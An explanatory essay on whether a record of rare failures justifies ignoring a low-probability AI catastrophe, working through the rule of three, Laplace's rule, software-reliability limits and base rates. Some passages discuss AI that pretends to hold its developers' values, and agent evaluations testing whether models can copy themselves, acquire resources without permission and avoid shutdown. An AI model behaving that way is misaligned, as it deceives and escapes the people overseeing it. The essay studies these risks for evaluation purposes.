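# When rare failures justify ignoring a low-probability AI catastrophe, and when they do not

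## What the rare-failure argument says

The rare-failure argument is a common reason for setting aside the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The argument is that because serious failures have been rare or absent, a catastrophe is improbable and people can ignore it. Everyone reasons this way about something. For example, people sit down to dinner without inspecting the ceiling, which is reasonable because ceilings in ordinary houses almost never fall. The dispute is over whether AI is similar enough to such cases for the same reasoning to apply.

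Several writers made the argument in September and October 2026, in reply to warnings from inside the AI industry. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

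### The two steps

Written out, the argument goes:

1. Serious failures have been rare, so a catastrophe is improbable.
2. A catastrophe is improbable, so people can ignore it.

Either step of the argument can fail while the other holds. The first is a claim about evidence, and it depends on how long the record is, what it covers, and whether it is evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. The second is a claim about decisions. It requires knowing how bad the catastrophe would be and how much it would take to guard against it, and counting past failures can't establish either.

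Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the record but rejected step one in a16z's October 2025 interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He said the fact that the technology so far "has not produced a really scary giant risk doesn't mean it never will."

The people who reject step two are more surprising, because many of them are sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction). After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Yet many of the sceptics found their own estimates too alarming to ignore. One described the risk as "low at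 a glance but far too high considering the stakes," and another remarked that for sceptics a 1% risk is a high risk.

Some people take step two without step one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who in 2024 called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing entirely on it distracts from more important problems. Mitchell thought it unlikely because she expected a superintelligent system to care about human values, not because of past failures. Franzen argues similarly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, partly because nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill everyone. These arguments are about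 how AI would behave or what it could do, and whether they are right doesn't depend on any record of past failures.

### Which failures have been rare

"Failures have been rare" can refer to quite different records, and the difference matters for what follows from them.

One argument that failures are rare rests on the record of AI systems, which seldom get what they have learned badly wrong. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. Grace recalls one gross failure, a face made of neon green goo, and guesses that developers could make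 such cases very rare if they cared to. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its values may be close enough to ours.

Grace presents this as a gap in the case for doom, not as a proof of safety, and says it holds only if training does not produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers wanted. That is a large condition, because such a system would also have a clean record for as long as it kept pretending.

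A sceptic can also appeal to the history of technology. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that nobody has developed an existentially deadly technology, that technology that kills more than a million people has never been cheap and easy to copy, and that supply chains have never been automated enough to run themselves. The sceptic can therefore place the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break with precedent. Altman makes a milder version of this argument in his interview with the investor Ben Horowitz. He says AI will do some "really bad stuff," as earlier technologies did ("all the way back to fire," Horowitz added), and society will develop guardrails. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related scholarly argument.

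This record at least concerns the right kind of event, but several of the commenter's "nevers" describe conditions that AI developers are working to end. The first on the list is that nobody has built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Both camps in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected something close to that by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

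The remaining version of the argument is about the people giving the warnings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists eminent people who wrongly predicted the end of the world. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war that nothing could prevent. Instead, the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. Mueller sees AI as the latest subject of the same alarmism. The columnist George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, likewise finds many apocalyptic warnings in the history of technology.

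In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026), a technology founder with a commercial interest in AI, says that "doomers" spent a decade predicting mass unemployment and switched to predicting extinction when the jobs did not disappear. Messer notes that US unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026.

A run of false alarms is a fair reason to trust the people raising them less. It is only indirect evidence about the technology. Steady employment counts against forecasts of mass unemployment, but it has little to do with whether people could control a much more capable system. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued from evidence about AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post, which declares that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they predicted that one model would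 improve itself and leave all the others behind, whereas the leading models were clustering around similar scores. This clustering does count against one route to disaster, but it described the race only at that time. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race "could change."

### What counts as a catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues document that people on both sides use "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Here, a catastrophe means an event in which AI, through accident, misuse or loss of human control, kills millions of people or does damage on a comparable scale that society cannot repair. A car crash or a failed hospital algorithm, however terrible for those involved, falls outside this definition.

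The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse." In such a collapse, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the human population stays below one million.

Whether technology has a clean record depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. No technology has ended humanity, so the record is clean at the existential threshold. The commenter who made that case had to exclude nuclear war and engineered pandemics, on the ground that they would probably leave survivors. If the threshold is a million deaths, the industrial weapons of the two world wars passed it by killing tens of millions. The threshold also affects how far people disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median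 estimates were much closer together, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried.

### Per use, per year and over a lifetime

A probability of failure means little unless we know whether it is per use or per year. Failure can be very unlikely in any one use and still happen often, because there are so many uses. a16z put ChatGPT's audience in October 2025 at 800 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a billion led to serious harm, there would be about 42 such harms a year.

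The chance per year hides a similar build-up. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the risk of failure is 0.1% a year, the risk over 30 years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same result when the risk is small, but too high a result when it is larger. At 1% a year, the risk over 30 years is 26%, not 30%. A power station might run for 30 years, but a single AI model may be in use for only a year or two before a successor replaces it, so the lifetime that matters for AI is usually that of the whole line of systems.

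Reversing the same formula converts forecasts over different periods into annual risks, so they can be compared. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year. Counting from 2023, the worried group's 20% by 2100 is about 0.3% a year, and the sceptics' 0.12% is roughly one in 64,000 a year. These conversions assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

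### Prior, likelihood ratio and expected value

A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence. A householder who wakes at night to a faint smell of burning might put the chance of a fire at 1%. Much of the disagreement over AI is about priors. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to less intelligent ones going extinct.

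A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence should move the prior. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the householder's smoke alarm is silent. If a working alarm misses one fire in 20 and never goes off without a fire, the chance of silence is 5% if there is a fire and 100% if there is none, so the ratio is 0.05. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by that ratio lowers the chance of a fire from 1% to about 0.05%. If the battery is dead, the alarm is silent whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of a fire stays at 1%.

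Both camps treat a clean record as some evidence that the risk is lower. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative questions was whether outside evaluators would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Years of progress without such a finding would have made the worried group less worried.

How strongly a period without catastrophe counts against a forecast depends on what the forecast claimed. Mueller complains that people who give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade are hard to prove wrong, because if nothing happens they can say they were "90 percent right." The complaint is fair, but it also means that a decade without extinction would be only weak evidence against their forecast. Such a decade has a 90% chance of happening if the forecast is right and a 100% chance if there is no risk, which gives a likelihood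 ratio of 0.9.

*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Someone with a 2% chance of losing a $600 bicycle to theft this year faces an expected loss of $12. A $10 lock that reliably stopped thieves would be worth buying, even though the bicycle would probably have been safe without it. The same calculation explains how a sceptic can find a small probability alarming. If the sceptics' 0.12% were entirely a chance of extinction, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people would be 9.6 million lives.

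There are two main alternatives to step two. Under expected-value reasoning, a precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected harm (the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do) by more than the precaution costs. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown the harm to be likely, which shifts the burden of proof. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio shifts it in the same way in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

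Anyone judging a particular rare-failure argument therefore has several questions to answer. The first four test the claim about evidence and the last two the claim about decisions:

1. How many trials does the record contain, and how high a probability of failure is still compatible with it?
2. Are the future systems at issue similar enough to the cases in the record?
3. If a catastrophe had happened or come close, would the record show it?
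4. If the resulting estimate is very low, how likely is it that the estimate itself is wrong?
5. Is the probability small enough to ignore, given the size of the loss and the cost of reducing the risk?
6. If no estimate deserves much trust, how should people decide?

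## Working out how much a failure-free record proves

A system with a clean record may seldom fail, or it may fail fairly often and have been lucky so far. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the record grows, and a short calculation shows how quickly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians stop accepting luck as an explanation when it would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so clean a record. The upper bound on *p* is therefore the value at which

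(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some claimed to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Under the rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3%. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. For shorter records, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better.

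Suppose a developer tests an AI model 10,000 times for some serious failure and never sees it. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 3/10,000, or 0.0003. If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure probability of 0.0003 would mean 300,000 failures a day. To get the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

A record counted in years usually has far fewer data points than one counted in tests. After five years without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% a year, and even 30 such years leave a bound of nearly 10%. Records of expensive one-off events have the same weakness. The 24 successful Space Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were consistent with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

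The 95% means that if *p* were above the bound, a failure-free record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance requires a prior for *p*.

### From a bound to an estimate

The bound is the worst case that the record leaves open, not a forecast. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion uses would pass them 99.999% of the time. At a billion uses a day, the first model fails 1,000 times a day and the second fails once, but passing all the tests is little help in distinguishing them. The clean tests therefore don't justify predicting either 300,000 failures a day or none.

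The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an actual estimate in the eighteenth century. Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats every probability of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial also succeeds is then

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

and the chance that it fails is 1/(*n* + 2). After 10,000 clean tests, that is about 0.0001, or a third of the upper bound. The two rules fit together. Under a uniform prior, the rule of three gives (almost exactly) the value that *p* has a 95% chance of being below, while Laplace's rule gives the average value of *p*.

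Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. From 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The formula is right only for someone who knows the count and nothing else, which is rarely the case.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the extra knowledge can matter. In its main example, a contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, which is 12 times the old agent's rate, although nobody had any reason to think the new agent was worse. Winkler and colleagues started with a prior that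 expected the old rate of 0.15% and gave a 95% chance that the new rate was no more than five times that. After the 167 patients, the expected risk fell to 0.022%, and there was a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.11%.

Someone with no opinion about the risk still has to choose a prior, because statisticians have several that are meant to represent ignorance. These priors usually give similar answers once there are some failures to count, but very different answers when there are none. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues found that the value with a 95% chance of exceeding the true risk could be 1.8% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on which of these priors they used.

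A high estimate of a risk isn't always the cautious one either. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test raised a false alarm, which it had never done before. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-alarm rate, the chance was only about 2%. Using a prior based on what experts knew about the test, it was 5.3%. The "conservative" estimate of the false-alarm rate made the disorder, which was the risk that mattered, look less likely.

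Medicines regulation has a milder version of the problem. Regulators want companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make them look more common than they are.

### Why a billion hours is so hard to prove

Engineers ran into the limits of what a failure-free record can prove when they began using software to control aircraft. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that aviation still uses this figure for functions such as flight control, and reports finding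 no comparable number in any major framework for regulating AI.

Could anyone show that a piece of software meets that standard? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out to answer this, and their reasoning applies to almost any clean record. They assumed that failures arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of running for *t*₀ hours without a failure is then e^(−λ*t*₀). To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they treated all values of λ as equally likely. Averaging over all the rates that could have produced *t*₀ clean hours, they found that the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

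*t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Under the formula, the same system has a 99.9% chance of getting through the next hour, but a low chance of getting through any period much longer than its record. A 99% chance of surviving a given period requires a failure-free record 99 times as long.

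Someone with no other knowledge of a system would have to watch it run for 10^9 hours without failure to have even odds that it will last another 10^9 hours. That is about 114,000 years for one machine, or 114 years for 1,000 machines running day and night.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their ignorant observer was unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who already had beliefs about the system. Suppose the system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has been tested for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer can conclude that the system meets this requirement only by starting with a 45.8% belief that it would last a million hours. The 1,000 failure-free hours then raise that to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence was there before the test began.

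Some software faults are so rare that no realistic amount of testing would find them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Each is negligible alone, but a large program can contain a great many of them.

### What can justify a strong prior

Very reliable systems do exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only because so many switches had run for so long. For a new system, most of the confidence has to come from sources other than its operating record, and Littlewood and Strigini discuss which ones conventional engineers use.

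Most importantly, engineers use design methods with a long history and a theory that predicts how the product will behave. A bridge designer does not need to watch 1,000 identical bridges, because the mechanics of steel is well understood. Engineers can also add a margin, since small errors in the theory matter much less if a beam can hold five times the load it will ever carry. They build prototypes and test them until the faults appear. When they need very high reliability, they keep designs simple and change as little as possible from one generation to the next, so most of the old record still applies.

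All of these work less well for software. A margin makes sense only if some stress, such as weight or heat, pushes the system gradually towards failure. Software tends to fail on a particular combination of inputs, and an almost identical input may cause no trouble. Small changes are less reassuring for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Mathematical proof helps, but it covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

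A developer's good reputation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten were extremely reliable, Laplace's rule still gives a one in 12 chance that the next one will not be. Littlewood and Strigini add that for most software methods, nobody has collected even that much evidence.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject and concluded that the basic message still held. Requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 10^−7 each time it was called on, whereas the proposed design for a new reactor needed 10^−9. Computers had become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests, which eased the shortage of trials, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that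 marks each result as a pass or a failure could be trusted. The paper also expressed disappointment that the industry still did not record how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

In the retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also point out that they never proposed a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers had often credited them with one. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and a program of a few lines is a very different case from a national air traffic control system. They write that they would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor should be in a claim.

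### How much a prior is worth

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a prior belief they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that belief, so the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the system.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who starts out only 10% sure of that needs 476 million.

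The least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt on a car that is only just worse than a human driver, since that is the unsafe car that takes the most clean miles to detect. An assessor who is 90% sure the car is safe starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the miles have to roughly double the odds. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 171.

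A strong prior therefore saves a lot of driving, but only if there is good evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues note that the core of a self-driving car relies on machine learning, and engineers can't yet prove such designs correct. They suggest that the prior could rest on a simpler safety system that does little more than stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional means. It is much less clear whether a general-purpose AI model could have a comparable safety system.

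### How far a short record moves a belief

The same reasoning works for a whole technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a 90% chance that it carries no risk at all. Five years then go by without a catastrophe. If the risk is real, the chance of five clean years was 0.99^5, or 95.1%. If there is no risk, it was 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.951, and the probability that the risk is real becomes

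(0.1 × 0.951)/(0.1 × 0.951 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.6%.

Five failure-free years have lowered the belief by less than half a percentage point. It would take about 74 such years to lower it to 5% and about 239 to reach 1%.

A short record does much more damage to a belief in a high risk:

| Annual risk, if the danger is real | Chance of five clean years | Belief that the danger is real, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
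| 1% | 95.1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 32.8% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

After five years without a catastrophe, anyone who thought a technology had an even chance of causing one each year should have almost given up that view, while anyone who feared a 1% annual risk should have barely changed their estimate. A sceptic can't use the five years to dismiss the 1% estimate, but they don't support it either. That estimate came from the prior, which needs its own defence.

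The calculation also assumes that the risk, if it exists, was present throughout the five years. If only later, more capable systems would be dangerous, those years would have been failure-free whether or not the risk exists, so the belief should stay at 10%.

### When the trials are not independent

All of these results assume that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, and that the trials are representative of future use. Whether they are representative is a question about which base rate to choose.

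The rule of three assumes that test results are independent. Suppose a developer's 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model always passes or fails all versions of a scenario together. The developer then has only 100 independent results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.03%. In the extreme case where one hidden factor decides every result, 10,000 tests provide no more evidence than one.

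Real systems are somewhere in between. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row in bad weather, and a program with corrupted memory may keep failing until someone restarts it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) say that independence is "only approximate, at best" for a system making one decision after another.

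Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used conservative Bayesian inference to study how a little doubt about whether tests are independent affects confidence in a system's reliability. Their assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The assessor also allows some probability that the tests are positively correlated, so that one result tends to repeat the last. As tests without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually starts to fall.

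A mediocre system would almost never pass a very long series of independent tests, but it could easily do so if the tests were all too easy or nobody detected the failures. As the clean run gets longer, those explanations become more likely relative to the possibility that the system is good but not perfect. An isolated failure or two can therefore leave the assessor more confident in the long run, because it suggests that the tests can detect failures.

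The exception is a system simple enough that it could have no faults, since a perfect system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao found that confidence in such a system levels off as the tests continue, rather than falling, at a level that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. If the assessor starts out 70% sure that the system is perfect and sees a 10% chance that the tests are correlated, Salako and Zhao's formula limits confidence to about 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. Nobody expects a large AI model to be free of faults, so the exception is unlikely to help there.

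Correlation matters particularly for AI because companies can accumulate use so quickly. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each spent an hour a week with it, they would pass a billion hours in nine days. This would be strong evidence about failures that strike one conversation at a time, provided somebody would notice them. It would be much weaker evidence about a failure with a shared trigger, such as an opportunity that no deployed model has had yet, because a billion hours without the trigger are in effect the same trial repeated.

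Changing the system causes a different problem, because it is unclear how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for the car that has driven its 69 million clean miles. Suppose its makers release a new version. If they are certain that it is no worse than the old one, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original, because the makers' strong prior was about the old version. The problem is worse for AI, because each new model is usually meant to do things that the old one could not.

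### When an AI agent can keep trying

Developers often test whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) could do something dangerous, such as acquire money and computers without permission. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators split it into milestones. They start the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones, and let it try several times. If it fails every time, they have a clean record. But this record only shows how single attempts turn out, and an agent in the real world might make hundreds.

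In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a record proves about a long series of attempts. They found that the answer depends heavily on what happens after a failure. They used a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, they asked how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

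- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record is enough for 169 attempts.
- If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the record is enough for only 10.

The calculation starts like the rule of three. If the agent passes each milestone with probability *p*, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^40. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives *p* ≈ 0.088, so the chance of success at each milestone could still be nearly one in 11.

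An agent that starts over after each failure must pass all four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. In 169 attempts, such a run could begin at 166 points, and 166 × 0.00006 is just under 1%. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit from 169 attempts to 185. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in 11.

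The gap widens quickly after that. At the same value of *p*, an agent making 100 attempts would have less than a 0.6% chance of finishing if failures reset its progress, and a 98% chance if they did not. To show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean results if failures reset progress and about 16 million if they do not. Whether an agent keeps its progress depends on practical details, such as whether its files and accounts survive a failed attempt.

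Treating the 40 failures as one record avoids a mistake that the rule of three invites, which is to calculate a separate upper bound for each milestone and multiply the four bounds together. Ten failures at a milestone give an upper bound of about 31%. The product of the four bounds would be about 150 times too high, because it assumes that the agent was very lucky at every milestone at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds.

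Other assumptions, if wrong, lead us to underestimate the risk. The figures of 169 and 10 hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This condition can fail if the agent learns from its failures, finds a route around a milestone, or makes attempts whose outcomes share a hidden cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has knowledge that lets it pass every milestone, and that without this knowledge it passes none. Multiplying the probabilities for two milestones gives one in 10,000, but the true chance of passing both is one in 100.

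Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests can't check this condition. They also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

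## Choosing the base rate

Before counting failures, people have to decide which cases to count. This group of comparable cases is the *reference class*, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the *base rate*. A surgeon about to operate can look at the last 100 operations of the same kind. There is no such obvious reference class for an AI system more capable than any that exists, and the estimate depends heavily on which one people choose.

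### Base-rate neglect

People often ignore a base rate even when they know it. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 people have a disease. A screening test detects nine of those 10, but it also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, it will flag nine people with the disease and about 500 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has less than a 2% chance of having the disease. A person who guesses 90% has ignored how rare the disease is.

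The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this mistake in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave participants short personality sketches, including one of a man named Jack, who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. Participants then estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

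The odds that Jack was an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high in the first group, because odds of 70 to 30 are 5.4 times odds of 30 to 70, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Another sketch suggested neither profession, and the median answer in both groups was 50%. Participants used the proportions correctly only when they had no sketch. In a related experiment, nearly everyone thought a tidy, unsociable student called Tom W. was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although those two fields had far more students.

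### The charge against each side

Each side in the dispute over AI can accuse the other of this mistake. A sceptic can say that a detailed story about AI escaping control, like the sketch of Jack, distracts people from the base rate, which here is how often predictions of doom have failed. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, warns that most stories are "far too specific to be probable." Someone who had collected 200 failed predictions of the end of the world could use Laplace's rule to give the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Eminent AI researchers have also been wrong about AI. According to Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has admitted that he wrongly forecast its effect on radiologists' jobs.

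*Memetic Judo #1*, an essay defending people who warn about AI, concedes that the argument from failed prophecies is valid but calls it weak because it naively extends a historical trend. Counting failed prophecies gives the same weight to a preacher who calculated a date from scripture and an engineer who reports what a system did in a test. The record also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to add it.

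People who fear AI can make the same objection to sceptics. A sceptic who says the base rate is zero because AI has never caused a catastrophe is relying on a few years of much less capable systems. By this reasoning, every kind of disaster had a base rate of zero before it first happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability above zero, however long the record without a catastrophe.

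### One risk, many base rates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the risk from superhuman AI using several reference classes. The table gives five of the results and two illustrative estimates made by applying Laplace's rule to round numbers.

| Reference class | Estimated chance of extinction | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A million software releases, none catastrophic | 0.0001% per release | A new AI model is about as dangerous as an ordinary update |
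| Recognised extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% (Freitas-Groff) | An AI with goals is no more dangerous than an asteroid |
| Incidents involving AI so far | 0.07% (Freitas-Groff) | The worst future incidents will follow the pattern of past ones |
| 200 failed predictions of doom | 0.5% per prediction | Today's warnings are no better founded than earlier ones |
| Threatening inventions, counted one by one | 0.6% (Freitas-Groff) | AI is one more invention |
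| Threatening inventions, counted by category | 6.3% (Freitas-Groff) | AI is a new category of invention |
| Species that met a much more capable newcomer | 6.7% (Freitas-Groff) | AI would affect people as people affected other animals |

The highest of these estimates is 67,000 times the lowest. Some are per event and others cover 50 years, but that difference accounts for little of the gap.

Software releases give the lowest estimate because there are so many of them, but hardly any could have caused a catastrophe even if everything had gone wrong. Adding another million spelling-checker updates to the count would halve the estimate without providing any new evidence about AI.

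The two figures for inventions come from the same history, in which no invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a prior that gives an expected risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless inventions. The 0.6% estimate counts 81 inventions, and the 6.3% estimate counts about seven categories. The answer can therefore change tenfold depending on whether dynamite and the machine gun count as two inventions or as one category, "weapons." Laplace's uniform prior would roughly double both figures.

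The base rate varies even within one reference class. Freitas-Groff's individual estimates for species that met a more capable newcomer ran from zero to 67%. Steinhardt suggests this may be because species differ in how vulnerable they are and newcomers differ in how much they depend on their prey. When humans spread around the world, extinctions were worst among large animals and mildest in Africa, where mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. Humans could also wipe out their prey because they ate many other things, whereas most predators starve as their prey becomes scarce.

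This is more useful than the average of 6.7% because it suggests what to look for with AI. One question is whether society will have time to adapt to each new level of capability. Another is whether AI will keep needing people to run power stations and chip factories, as a predator with only one prey species depends on that species.

Critics of this kind of exercise call it "reference class tennis," because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise is still informative, since it shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low estimate. Some evidence also supports starting from base rates. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded in 1993 that forecasting from similar past cases was "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Philip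 Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

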